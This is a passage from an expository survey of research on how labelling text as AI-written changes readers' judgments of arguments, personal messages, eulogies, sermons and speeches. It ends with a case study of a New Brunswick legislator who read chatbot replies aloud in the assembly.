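The penalty may also depend on the text. If the chatbot's talk had scored 4 under the AI label, the label would have lowered its rating by three points but the teacher's by only one, perhaps because the label drew attention to stock phrases in the chatbot's talk that readers had overlooked. Statisticians call this an interaction, and researchers cannot detect it if they use only AI-written texts. They also need a group that sees no label to tell whether the AI label lowers ratings or the human label raises them.

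*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a vaccination study in which people rated GPT-3's messages above real ones from the CDC, the US public health agency, when they didn't know the sources, but preferred the CDC's when they did. Some of that reversal may reflect distrust of AI, but some may reflect respect for the CDC as a medical authority, so true labels alone can mislead about how much people distrust AI.

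In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) tested how author labels affect readers' judgments of literary style. They used 30 passages from an English translation of *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 rewrote the story in the same 30 styles from brief instructions. Each of 556 people then read five pairs of passages, one by Queneau and one by GPT-4, and chose the passage in each pair that better matched the named style. They chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with true labels, and 61.5% when the labels were swapped so that GPT-4's passage was presented as human and Queneau's as AI.

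The average of the two labelled figures is 54.7%, almost the same as the unlabelled one. The labels therefore seem to have moved choices by about seven percentage points in either direction, without changing a slight underlying preference for GPT-4's writing. But the human label named Queneau, so part of the effect may be due to a famous author's name. The 13 language models that did the same task reacted even more strongly than people. They chose GPT-4's passages 29.8% of the time with true labels and 64.1% with swapped ones, so using language models as judges doesn't remove the labels' effect.

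### Palmer and Spirling's contest of arguments

In a 2024 article, the political scientists Palmer and Spirling compared crowd workers' arguments for and against various positions in US politics with a language model's. For four of the prompts, they had the model generate 300 arguments to find out how many usable ones they could expect, and they selected which responses to include in the comparison.

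In one study, crowd workers compared arguments written by humans with arguments written by a model and decided which were stronger. A randomly chosen group of these judges was told who had written the arguments. The judges who weren't told found the model's arguments at least as convincing as the human ones, while those who were told preferred the human arguments.

Because the assignment was random, knowing who wrote the arguments is the best explanation for the change. A few more people in the informed group failed to complete the task properly, but this would matter only if they would have judged differently from those who finished. The informed judges saw only true labels. They also compared two arguments at once, so the result could come from a penalty for the machine, a bonus for the human or both.

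Palmer and Spirling call their findings "possibility" results, which is apt because the study compared selected texts. The findings show that a model can produce arguments this good when people select from its output, but not how often an ordinary prompt would produce them. The comparison is also limited because the human writers were crowd workers, who may never have written a speech.

The researchers suggest that voters may prefer human arguments because they see language models as dangerous. This is a guess about motives, and judges may also have sided with a fellow human or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers also warn politicians about the "liar's dividend", the advantage dishonest people gain when they can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. If an AI label weakens an argument, politicians have a reason to label their opponents' speeches as AI-written.

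*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment with a similar result. People judged the same arguments to be significantly less persuasive when they were attributed to an AI than to a human, especially a human expert. In both experiments, people judged the arguments, so it is unclear whether their opinions on the issue changed.

### Whether the label changes opinions

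In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) asked 1,601 Americans to rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, before and after reading a message in favour of it. The policies concerned geoengineering, importing drugs, paying college athletes and making social media platforms liable for content. The researchers chose issues that people seldom discuss and that don't divide the parties, because readers with weak opinions are easier to persuade, and a label can reduce a message's effect only if the message persuades people.

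Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint with the same title that they had GPT-4o write one message per policy in June 2024, using evidence and expert endorsement. They edited the text only to correct factual errors. Everyone assigned to a policy read the same message. One group read that it came from an "expert AI model" trained in US policy, another read that a policy expert with the same training had written it, and a third read that it was simply information.

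The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The rise was 1.04 points smaller under the AI label than under the human one, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.89 points smaller to 0.80 points larger. The rises under the AI label and with no label differed by 0.11 points, with an interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was, how confident they were in their opinion or whether they would share it.

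The experiment found no penalty for the AI label, but that doesn't prove that none exists. The researchers designed it to detect a difference of three points between the AI and human labels. The results make it unlikely that the AI label removed half of the persuasive effect, but it could have removed a quarter.

Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, so they had not simply ignored the labels. When the researchers left out the 86 who didn't believe it, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points, and its interval only just included zero. That comparison is harder to interpret, because twice as many people had doubted the human label as the AI one. If some people doubted the human label because they thought the message was poor, leaving them out would make that label look more effective than it was.

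The comparison with unlabelled messages is the relevant one for a law that requires AI labels, since human writing would normally carry no label. But some readers who saw no label still suspected an AI. When the researchers asked this group who had written the message, 31% said an AI and 39% said a person.

The clearest exception was among older people, who responded worse to the AI label than to the human one by an estimated 3.13 points. The interval runs from 0.46 to 5.80, so the penalty could be trivial or large. Gallegos and colleagues tested five characteristics, and the four besides age (party, education, experience with AI and prior knowledge of the policy) showed no such effect. The result needs repeating, but a retired teacher speaking to other retired people would have some reason to care about it.

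Evidence from conversations is mixed. Gallegos and colleagues cite research in which people's beliefs changed about as much whether they thought they were talking to an AI or a person. But *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of health research, describes an experiment in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Belief in the theories fell even among those who thought they were talking to an AI, but it fell further among those who thought they were talking to a human.

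### When an AI source gets a better hearing

An AI label may even help when the message opposes what the reader already believes. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, gave people arguments against their own side on healthcare, vaccination or gun control. In each of four experiments, only the stated source of the message differed between participants.

The first two experiments used a message about universal healthcare. Some people believed that ChatGPT had produced it. The others believed that it came from another participant, in the first experiment, or from an expert on the topic, in the second. Their average ratings were:

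| Rating | ChatGPT | Another participant | ChatGPT | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 4.14 | 4.64 | 4.21 | 5.06 |
| Informativeness | 6.16 | 5.30 | 6.35 | 5.82 |
| Intent to persuade | 5.17 | 5.59 | 5.26 | 6.54 |

Participants saw ChatGPT as less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading than either human source. They rated even the human expert as less informative than ChatGPT. Calling the human an expert may have made them seem more like an advocate, but this comparison is between two experiments with different participants.

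In the third experiment, 529 people read a message about vaccination. Those who thought it came from Google's Bard were more receptive to it, and more willing to share it and look for similar information, than those who thought it came from a social media influencer. In the fourth, 665 people read a message about gun control. Those who thought it came from PaLM 2, a Google model, were again more receptive than those who thought it came from an advocacy group. They also felt warmer towards the other side, with an average rating of 40.5 compared with 36.0.

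The last two experiments compared AI with human sources that readers were unlikely to trust much. Readers expect an advocacy group to push its case, and they have little reason to trust an influencer about vaccines. The comparison with the expert is fairer, but for that experiment Lu and colleagues report only how people perceived the source. Most of their evidence concerns openness to a message, and they say their evidence of opinion change is preliminary.

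In Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion*, Tormala says people assume an opponent is uninformed, biased and trying to win, so "we often don't want to hear it". That would explain why Gallegos and colleagues got a different result. Their readers had weak opinions about college athletes' pay and didn't see a policy expert as an opponent, so they had little resistance for an apparently neutral source to reduce. Tormala also warns that the effect doesn't depend on whether the message is true, so it could help misinformation spread.

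If the advantage comes from seeming neutral, it should shrink when people think the AI has taken a side. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested this with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each held an economic view that most economists reject, and ChatGPT tried to change their mind in a three-round conversation. Some first read a short warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The warning reduced the persuasive effect by 28%, and people who read it argued back more.

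News readers may not regard AI as neutral. Zoizner and colleagues (2025) found that Americans trusted AI-labeled news no more than news from the opposing party's outlets and were no more willing to read it, while they strongly preferred their own side's outlets. These participants were evaluating competing news sources, whereas those in *Receptive to AI* were shown an unwelcome argument. An AI label might therefore make people less likely to choose an article from the other side but more patient with it once they are reading.

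The benefit is unlikely to extend to the library talk. The teacher picked the side, asked the chatbot for a one-sided case and delivered it in person. The audience can see a person with a stake in the argument, and learning that a chatbot supplied the wording won't make that person neutral.

### Ratings of the text, and guesses about the work behind it

An AI label can lower people's opinion of a text even if they still prefer it to a human one. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025), 846 people chose between human and AI answers to popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow. People generally preferred the AI answers, though the preference was weaker among those who could see the true sources. The AI answers were also longer on average, which may have made them more appealing whether or not the sources were shown. The size of the labels' effect is uncertain,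 partly because the paper calculated its margins of error by grouping participants by gender, and two groups are too few for that method.

The penalty for a supposed AI author was clearer for scripts. The Institute for Public Relations summarizes a May 2023 survey of 260 US adults by Rachel Son and colleagues. Readers were equally absorbed in scripts written by people and by a program, but they enjoyed scripts more when they thought a human had written them.

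In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) found no reliable penalty for crediting short fiction to an AI. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two stories of about 200 words and showed each participant one of them. One group saw the story credited to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", another saw it credited to Claude, "an AI system specialized in creative writing", and a third saw no author. Participants rated the story from 1 to 7 for creativity, enjoyment, originality and whether they would recommend it. They also estimated how long the author had spent writing and refining it.

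| Stated author | Average of the four ratings | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| J. Taylor | 4.72 | 148 minutes |
| None | 4.37 | 75 minutes |
| Claude | 4.52 | 6 minutes |

The times are geometric means, a kind of average that limits the influence of extreme answers. A few enormous guesses pushed the ordinary average for J. Taylor to almost 19 hours.

The differences in ratings were small enough to be due to chance. Stories with no stated author scored lowest, which would be unexpected if the AI label simply put readers off. But with only 254 participants in the analysis, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The published averages are consistent with Claude's name lowering ratings by up to about 0.6 points, compared with J. Taylor's, or raising them by up to about 0.2. The analysis also left out 43 of the original 300 participants because they couldn't correctly recall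 the author label, so it doesn't account for real readers who overlook a label and therefore don't react to it.

People thought the same story had taken a human author about 23 times as long to write as it had taken Claude, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Those who gave longer estimates also tended to enjoy the story more, and this was true among people who believed Claude had written it. Imagining more work may have made them enjoy the story more, or enjoying it may have led them to conclude that it took more work. Todasco and Cesare didn't vary the apparent effort separately, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

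Opposite reactions can also average out to nearly zero. Participants with a low opinion of AI were more willing to recommend the story when they thought J. Taylor had written it. Participants with a high opinion of AI showed no such preference.

### Ratings of the person who used AI

J. Taylor's readers judged a story, and nobody in that experiment had passed off Claude's work as their own. The study by Nakano and colleagues is much closer to the library talk. Its Japanese participants rated a supposed human author before and after learning that AI had produced part of the text, which gave 990 pairs of ratings. The higher the stated percentage of AI writing, the further ratings of the author fell on every measure.

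Disclosure lowered ratings of trustworthiness, caring and likability most when the text was a personal message. It lowered ratings of competence less for persuasive texts than for factual descriptions. But the persuasive category combined the campaign speech with a comment on a news article and an apology letter, and the speech accounted for only 55 of the 990 pairs, spread over 11 stated percentages. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about campaign speeches in particular.

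Participants also explained their ratings. In 103 comments, they complained that the author had put in too little effort or had handed over the thinking, and 77 of these came from people who had read that AI produced at least half the text. In another 144 comments, they questioned the author's credibility or expertise. One reader thought a persuasive text was well written but said that learning AI had produced 20% of it "made it feel like it lacked a soul", much as Rabbi Franklin had said of ChatGPT.

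The most common kind of comment, however, with 183 instances, was that the author had used AI appropriately, as an assistant. These were mostly about texts in which the stated AI share was below half. Participants who knew more about AI were more tolerant of its use. In 58 comments, participants reacted favourably to being told that AI had written none of the text, so this claim can raise an author's standing even when it is false.

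### How an argument can survive when its author's reputation doesn't

These experiments suggest that an AI label may lower people's regard for whoever sent a message while leaving the message nearly as persuasive. Much of this pattern comes from comparing different studies, which is risky because Nakano and colleagues asked people in Japan about authors, while Gallegos and colleagues asked Americans about policies. But *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment on advice that found both results in the same people. When they learned that AI had written the advice, they rated its source as less competent, but their ratings of the advice and their willingness to use or share it didn't change.

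One likely reason is that readers can assess an argument without knowing much about its author. If the teacher argues that the library is the only warm public building open on winter evenings, listeners can check that against what they know of the town. They can't check so easily whether the teacher cares about the library, so they may treat careful wording as evidence that the teacher does. The wording stops being evidence once they know that a chatbot produced it in a few seconds. The fiction experiment shows that a label can drastically change estimates of effort, and the Japanese comments show that some readers think less of an author who made little effort.

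The labels also described different situations. The messages about drug imports and college athletes were attributed to an expert or an AI as author, with no named sender whose reputation could suffer (in Goffman's terms, no visible principal). In the Japanese experiment, a person had presented the text as their own and then turned out not to have written all of it. Part of the fall in trust may be a reaction to that discovery, and trust might have fallen less if the author had mentioned the AI at the start.

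Persuasion and regard for the speaker are harder to separate when a speech depends on the speaker's character. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reviews three studies by Ji and Zhang of messages correcting false health claims. People rated the AI-written messages higher than the human ones on emotion and argument but lower on source credibility, and all three qualities contributed to persuasion. An AI label made the messages less persuasive, though strong arguments made up for part of the loss. Gallegos and colleagues suspect that their own messages stayed persuasive despite the label because they relied on facts, and expect that a more personal style could lose more. A talk that asks the town to trust someone who taught its children for thirty years would therefore be more likely to lose persuasiveness under an AI label than one about heating and opening hours.

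Timing may also matter. The Americans who read about public policy saw the label with the message, so they could discount the argument as they read it. At the town meeting, the audience has listened, agreed and applauded before the teacher mentions the chatbot. The Japanese participants learned about the AI at a similar point, but they rated only the author again. None of these experiments measured people's opinions on an issue again after they learned about the AI, so they don't show whether listeners persuaded to keep the library open would return to their earlier view.

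## Apologies, toasts, eulogies and sermons

People listening to an apology, a wedding toast or a eulogy mainly want to know whether the speaker means it. By contrast, they can accept an argument for keeping a library open while thinking less of the person who made it. Listeners can't directly observe whether a speaker means something, so researchers ask people how sincere or authentic someone seems. *The illusion of empathy* defines authenticity in the usual way, as a match between what a person feels and what they express. By that definition, a eulogy can describe the dead accurately and still seem inauthentic if the mourners doubt that the speaker feels the grief it expresses.

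Some people already use chatbots for these occasions. InsideHook's *The “Agony” or ChatGPT* describes Americans who used them for wedding speeches, and a Denver couple who wrote their vows with two AI programs in 2023. But most of the experiments used written messages.

### What people assume when nobody mentions AI

The most useful experiments compare people who know that a sender used AI with people who have heard nothing about it. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), Zhu and Molnar asked 647 American adults to imagine receiving an email from Alex. Each participant read one of four messages: a close friend's thanks for help after a broken leg, a nanny's job application, a data analyst's cover letter, or a colleague's comments on a marketing proposal. ChatGPT wrote all four, at about 230 words each, and the researchers lightly edited them. The thank-you email is effusive, telling the friend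 that they "stepped in like a ray of sunshine".

After reading the message, three of the four groups learned something about how Alex had produced it. Everyone then rated Alex from 1 to 7 on ten traits, including sincerity, trustworthiness, diligence and intelligence. The table shows the overall impression of Alex in standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary), where 0 is the average for everyone who read the same message.

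| What participants learned | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| It could be either Alex's or a chatbot's | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

The gap between the second and last rows is very large for a psychology experiment, and much clearer than any that researchers have found by putting AI labels on political arguments. When participants wrote down their first impressions, one called Alex "lazy and insincere", and another said they would have been hurt that Alex hadn't taken the time to thank them personally. Negative words made up 3.2% of these comments in the AI group and 0.8% in the group that believed Alex had written the email.

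Participants who were told nothing about who wrote the message liked Alex as much as those who knew that Alex had written every word. Any real difference between these two groups is unlikely to be larger than about 0.14. Telling participants that a person wrote the message therefore seems not to have raised Alex's ratings, and the penalty came from the AI label lowering them.

The results mean that a sender who uses AI secretly gets full credit for the message, while one who admits it loses that credit and more. The harsh ratings predict how people react when the sender confesses or is found out. Recipients normally aren't told that a chatbot wrote an apology, so the ratings don't describe how they normally receive one.

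Even a hint that a chatbot might have done the writing had only a modest effect. If people in the "could be either" group were averaging the two possibilities, their ratings imply that they saw about a 19% chance that a chatbot was the writer. Zhu and Molnar point out that these people may instead have been giving Alex the benefit of the doubt, since wrongly accusing a friend can do more harm than wrongly trusting one. A wedding guest who half suspects that a chatbot wrote the best man's speech has the same reason to give him the benefit of the doubt.

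The researchers ran a second experiment seven months later, in case the public had become more suspicious. Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* that it had 654 new participants and used different messages: a social media post about an internship, texts apologizing for a cancelled dinner, and a dating profile. The pattern was the same. Participants also estimated the sender's time and mental effort, and how accurately the message reflected the sender's feelings. Those who knew about the chatbot gave lower estimates for all three. Those who were told nothing assumed as much mental effort as those told that a person wrote the message.

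In the statistical analysis, lower ratings for mental effort and accuracy accounted for the entire penalty. This is consistent with people punishing a lack of effort but doesn't prove it, because someone who has already decided that the sender is a fraud may also give them a lower rating for effort.

### Users of AI are no more suspicious

Participants' own habits made little difference. In the first experiment, 46% said they had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. Yet on average they guessed that only 42% of Americans, and 34% of their friends, relatives and close colleagues, had ever done so.

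In an article republished by Katie Couric Media as *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written*, Molnar reports that people who used AI at least every other day were slightly more lenient when they learned the sender had used it. When nobody mentioned AI, they were as trusting as everyone else.

The heavy AI users in Russell and colleagues' study recognized AI-written articles, but they were paid to look for them. Familiarity with AI may help people who are already checking without prompting others to check.

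These results may not apply to a toast or a eulogy. The participants were only imagining Alex, so no friendship was at stake, and the AI condition was extreme because Alex had not changed a word. The ten trait ratings also rose and fell together so closely that they amount to a single overall impression. The first experiment therefore shows that people thought less of Alex in general, but not that they marked Alex down more for sincerity than for, say, intelligence.

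None of the messages was a speech, either. Molnar recommends that anyone who wants a message to seem heartfelt phone, leave a voicemail or say it in person, as a wedding speaker already does. Schroeder and Epley found that people were more likely to think a human wrote a text when they heard it, so wedding guests may be even less suspicious than Alex's readers.

### Which tasks draw the harshest judgements

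Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025), in *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, ran six preregistered studies in which 3,935 British participants judged people for using programs such as ChatGPT for tasks ranging from computer code to love letters. Participants judged people most harshly for outsourcing love letters, apologies and wedding vows, and criticised them far less for outsourcing recipes and schedules, according to Collins in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*.

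Participants saw people who used AI for personal messages as less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier, even when the writing was high quality. Being honest about the AI or having a good reason for using it didn't prevent this, according to the University of Kent's summary of the research. Participants also thought less of the work itself.

Claessens and colleagues conclude that effort matters partly because of what people infer from it. People don't expect a friend to labour over a timetable, so they infer nothing about the friendship from a quick one. Vows are supposed to take effort, so a bridegroom who avoids it seems to care less about the marriage. Collins mentions a newlywed who described on Reddit how hurt she was to discover that ChatGPT had written her partner's vows. By the same logic, audiences would probably judge an AI-written toast to an old friend almost as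 severely as AI-written vows, and a chairperson's AI-written welcome to a conference much less severely.

Baronchelli (2026) argues similarly in *The love letter problem* that love letters matter, even though most are badly written, because the recipient knows that somebody gave up an evening to write one. If a good letter takes ten seconds to produce, the recipient can no longer tell whether the sender spent an evening on it, and people who did come under suspicion. Baronchelli describes enjoying a stranger's detailed praise of his papers for about ten seconds before wondering whether a chatbot had written it.

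Zhu and Molnar's participants had no such doubts, at least during the period of the study. Molnar suspects that academics are unusually alert to AI writing because they spend so much time worrying about students' essays. When people do suspect AI use, they can suspect the wrong person. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* examined typed conversations in which software offered some participants ready-made replies. People thought worse of partners they believed were using these replies, but partners who actually used more of them came across as more cooperative and friendlier.

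### How much help is too much

Alex's email came entirely from a chatbot, but many speakers use one only for part of the work. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found a penalty both for messages written with AI assistance and for messages AI wrote alone. The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* describes a study of 1,100 professionals in which AI made managers' routine emails seem more professional, but managers risked losing their employees' trust with medium or high levels of help. Light corrections may therefore be fairly safe, at least in an office.

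Audiences may be less forgiving of AI help with apologies. Good Morning America describes an experiment about a colleague who apologizes in a second language, using AI tools to translate or complete sentences. Everyone read the same apology, but people who knew about the tools were less likely to believe that it expressed genuine emotion. Yet such a speaker may have chosen every sentiment and needed help only with the English. Omri Asscher, one of the researchers, suspects that people would react the same way to eulogies and wedding vows, though the experiment didn't include them.

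Such results may arise partly because readers stop treating the message as evidence about the sender. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) tested apologies and messages that blamed somebody, with and without an AI label. Readers thought the labelled messages revealed less about the sender's moral character. An apology normally suggests a warm person, but it suggests this less strongly with the label. This can't fully explain Alex's ratings, because some participants called Alex lazy. If they had only lost a reason to think well of Alex, they would have had no opinion either way.

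*AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) found no evidence that labelling text messages as AI-assisted harmed people's opinion of them. Its participants were mainly university students in science and engineering, who may mind AI assistance less than most people, and the study could have missed a small effect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every audience will react as strongly as Zhu and Molnar's.

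Admitting to AI use isn't always the worse choice. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) reports that people preferred open use to secret use when they compared the two directly. This is consistent with the penalty Alex suffered. A best man who mentions the chatbot at the start will probably do worse than one whose AI use is never discovered, but better than one whose AI use is discovered later.

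### Help from another person

Listeners may object to AI help in particular or to help from anyone. In an experiment described in ScienceBlog's *AI can help write a message to a friend*, Bingjie Liu, Jin Kang and Lewen Wei asked 208 adults to imagine a longtime friend named Taylor. Participants wrote to Taylor about burnout, a dispute at work or an approaching birthday. They then learned that Taylor had drafted a reply and revised it alone, with an AI program, or with a member of an online writing community.

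When Taylor had used AI, participants thought the behaviour less appropriate, were less satisfied with the friendship and were less sure that Taylor liked them. They reacted just as badly when the help came from a person. In both cases they thought Taylor had made less effort. Taylor had written the first draft in every version of the story, so help with revision alone was enough to cause these reactions.

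Wei, Kang and Liu, in *What if I Use Help for This?*, found a similar pattern across a wider range of activities. They asked 114 Americans how inappropriate it would be for a close friend to get help with 25 things that friends do for each other, either from an online community such as Reddit or from an AI system. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers mean more inappropriate, the averages for some of them were:

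| What the friend does | Help from people online | Help from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a news story | 2.62 | 2.85 |
| Writes a gratitude letter | 3.37 | 3.90 |
| Writes supportive messages | 4.53 | 5.34 |
| Writes a poem | 4.61 | 5.14 |
| Writes a birthday card | 5.09 | 5.14 |
| All 25 activities | 3.78 | 4.02 |

Only 10 to 16 people rated each activity, so the differences within a single row are unreliable. The overall pattern is more reliable. The more an activity called for sincere effort and personal judgement, the more people objected to either kind of help, and those who objected to one kind usually objected to the other.

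So for personal messages, much of what looks like hostility to AI may be hostility to delegating the job at all. But the human helpers in both studies were strangers on the internet. If a grandson writing a eulogy asks his grandmother's sister for stories, the family may well take it as a sign he cares. Neither study included a paid speechwriter, the closest human equivalent of a chatbot that writes the whole speech.

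### The case against AI eulogies

*Don't let AI give your eulogy* (Blashki, 2026), an article published by the University of Melbourne, begins with a speech at a colleague's retirement party. The speech was generous, well paced and "utterly lifeless", and Blashki thinks that by about the third paragraph everyone had realized that AI was involved. Blashki doesn't say whether the speaker confirmed this. People also write lifeless speeches without AI, so the guests' impression is weak evidence that AI was used.

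Blashki mainly argues that people speaking about someone they love start with a feeling and look for words to convey it, whereas a chatbot produces words with no feeling behind them. He or she also argues that mourners want to hear from a particular person, including the odd phrases and digressions that a program would remove. Blashki accepts using AI for background information, suggestions and tidying up, and calls it a potential lifeline for speakers who are dyslexic, under stress or working in a second or third language.

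The article also cites a brain study in which people showed less beta-wave activity, a sign of mental processing, when they heard an AI-synthesized voice than when they heard natural speech. As Blashki acknowledges, the study tested synthetic voices, not written text. A daughter who reads aloud a chatbot's eulogy for her father speaks in her own voice, so the study gives no reason to think that the mourners' brains would respond differently to the wording.

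A better point is that mourners know the speaker. Blashki concedes that people are poor at recognizing AI-written text when they read isolated samples. Zhu and Molnar's participants didn't know how Alex usually wrote, so they couldn't notice that a message sounded unlike Alex. A family might notice at once if a plain-spoken uncle began to talk about resilience and cherished journeys. But people often become more formal at funerals, and some copy phrases from sympathy cards. Researchers could test whether knowing the speaker helps by having relatives and strangers listen to the same eulogies.

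A bereaved person may also have a good reason to use a chatbot. The Prindle Institute (2023) observes that AI-written condolences lack some of the thought that is supposed to count. But it asks whether leaving the first draft to a program that feels nothing could be a mercy, since thinking deeply about grief can revive old trauma. A widower who can't bring himself to start writing isn't showing that he cared too little, and mourners who understand this may not hold the chatbot against him. They might still do so to some extent, though, since a good reason didn't remove the penalty in the British research.

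### Sermons

A sermon is partly an argument and partly a personal message. Rabbi Joshua Franklin's congregation could assess ChatGPT's reading of the Joseph story without knowing who wrote the sermon. But the sermon was also about vulnerability, and a preacher who speaks about vulnerability seems to be sharing something personal.

Franklin prevented that impression by saying beforehand that the words weren't his, so nobody had reason to feel that he had faked a confession. Zhu and Molnar's results suggest that if he had never told the congregation, they would have given him credit for the thought and the feeling. If he had told them only afterwards, their reaction might have been closer to the one Alex got.

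His own objection, that the program can't really understand what people need to hear, is about a different part of the job. A rabbi may know which family in the congregation has just lost someone and change a line because of it, but a chatbot can account for the loss only if the rabbi mentions it in the request.

In 2026 Pope Leo XIV told priests not to use AI to write their homilies, the sermons given at Mass. His advice is about what a priest should do, so it would apply even if no parishioner could tell the difference. If parishioners found out that a priest had used AI, their reaction might depend on how they had assumed he wrote his homilies. Many preachers borrow from published sermons, and a congregation that expects this has less reason to take the wording as proof that the preacher spent a week reflecting. It might forgive a borrowed explanation of a parable more easily than a borrowed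 story about the priest's own doubts.

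## Legislators who read out AI-written speeches

On June 9, 2026, Bill Oliver, a Progressive Conservative legislator in New Brunswick, Canada, accidentally revealed to the Legislative Assembly that a chatbot had worked on his speech. About half an hour in, he read out, "Here's a more natural, flowing version of that section", which the rest of the sentence described as closer to a legislative speech than to a series of short points. He carried on, and a few minutes later introduced "a more developed and flowing version of the same section". After a few more minutes he began, "This section adds roughly", then stopped and excused himself, according to *How Many Times Do I Have to Tell You?*, a post on the legal humour blog Lowering the Bar that relays a CBC report.

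The debate that day was on Bill 46, the Energy Sector Consumer Advocate Act (Legislative Assembly of New Brunswick, *Journal of Assembly*, 2026). CKOM reported that the government wanted an advocate to represent residents and small businesses before the board that sets energy rates, and to investigate their complaints. Just before his first slip, Oliver read out a warning that people often expect advocacy offices to do more than they have the power to do, as quoted in *Canadian politician mindlessly reads AI-generated speech, prompt and all* (Beschizza, 2026). That is a fair point about the bill, but it would apply equally well to almost any new ombudsman.

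The stray sentences were the chatbot's replies, although Oliver and much of the press called them AI prompts, which are what a user types. They suggest that the speech took several rounds of work. Somebody apparently had a section in short points, asked the chatbot to turn it into a speech, then asked for more. The third reply would probably have continued with a number of words or minutes, so length may have been part of the request. The short points could have been Oliver's own, or the chatbot could have produced them earlier.

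The official recording shows no sign that any other member noticed, according to a Canadian Press report in L'Écho de Laval (2026). This is weak evidence about whether legislators can recognize machine-written prose, because the words made it clear that a machine had written them, and still nobody commented. The other members may not have been listening, or may have been too polite to interrupt. By contrast, the conference audience that heard Vaus and Weiss read out 3,000 words of nonsense asked about it afterwards.

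The speech went unnoticed online for more than six weeks. Daily Hive's *'Get this fossil out'* (2026) describes a clip spreading from Reddit in late July, and CBC's *MLA under scrutiny after reading AI-written speech in New Brunswick Legislature* (2026) reported that Oliver had confirmed using AI. In a July 29 statement, he said he had used it to help prepare speaking notes and hadn't reread the text carefully enough. When he printed the final version, he said, "AI prompts were not removed, which were spoken by me". He added that AI should never replace people's ability to express their own thoughts and convictions, and that the speech's substance reflected his own feelings.

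That last claim could well be true. In Goffman's terms, Oliver was still the principal, committed to opposing the bill on the grounds he gave. But the slip shows that for at least two sentences he was only the animator, voicing words without taking in what they meant. Listeners who had assumed he was thinking about what he said had reason to wonder whether he was doing so in the rest of the speech.

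### What people objected to

Glen Savoie, the interim leader of Oliver's party, treated the affair as a proofreading mistake. "Look, we're all human," he said, and promised to work towards making sure members' own voices were heard in the legislature.

Megan Mitton of the Green Party had broader complaints, which better proofreading would not have resolved. Lowering the Bar reports that she complained that the speech was boring and hard to listen to, that it took up time the legislature could have spent on more important work, and that voters hadn't elected anyone to have AI write 40-minute speeches.

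The next day, June 10, according to the Legislative Assembly of New Brunswick, members voted 26 to 17 to limit debate on 11 bills, including Bill 46, to a total of 42 hours, counting the hours already spent since May 12. Oliver voted against the limit. The 42 hours had already run out, so Bill 46 went through its remaining stages that afternoon. Oliver's speech had used some of the time available for discussing all 11 bills, which makes the complaint about time easy to understand.

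Opposition members were giving long speeches to delay bills well before chatbots existed, but AI makes such speeches easier to produce. In the Canadian House of Commons in November 2024, an MP complained that Conservatives had given 172 of the last 190 or so speeches in a prolonged filibuster, and that they were all the same speech. The MP thanked God for AI, which the Conservatives could ask to "change up the speech a bit" to get another one instantly (openparliament.ca, 2024). The MP offered no evidence that they had done so, but by then suggesting that a chatbot wrote a dull speech was already an easy way to insult it.

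The journalist Justin Ling objected to politicians having chatbots do their thinking. In a Toronto Star column that Beschizza quotes, Ling called the speech a facile criticism of the bill. Ling also warned against depending on AI owned by American companies, but argued that Canadians would still hate the practice if that problem were fixed. Ling welcomes the angry reaction online as evidence that ordinary people reject what elites are happy to do. This reads too much into the reaction, because people may share a funny clip without having a settled view of AI in politics, and those who saw nothing wrong with the speech had little reason to post about it.

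### Legislators who said they had used a chatbot

Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, got a much gentler reception in January 2023, when he read the US House a two-paragraph speech supporting a bill for a joint American and Israeli centre for AI research. He and his office told the press that ChatGPT had written it. Auchincloss had asked the chatbot for 100 words and refined the request several times before getting a version he wanted to read. His staff believed it was the first AI-written speech given in Congress. He said he hoped it would start a debate about AI.

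Mette Frederiksen, then Denmark's prime minister, did the same in parliament at the end of May 2023. She read out a passage and within minutes told members that ChatGPT had written it. She said it had got some details of the government's programme wrong, but that she found what it could do both fascinating and frightening.

These speeches differed from Oliver's in more than disclosure. Both of the 2023 texts were short, both speakers had evidently read them beforehand, and both used the text to make a point about AI, so the speeches were partly demonstrations. Frederiksen would have struggled to show what ChatGPT could do without using it, whereas Oliver had no such reason to use it for a speech about electricity bills. ChatGPT was also new in early 2023, and a legislator who did the same today would probably get less credit for originality.

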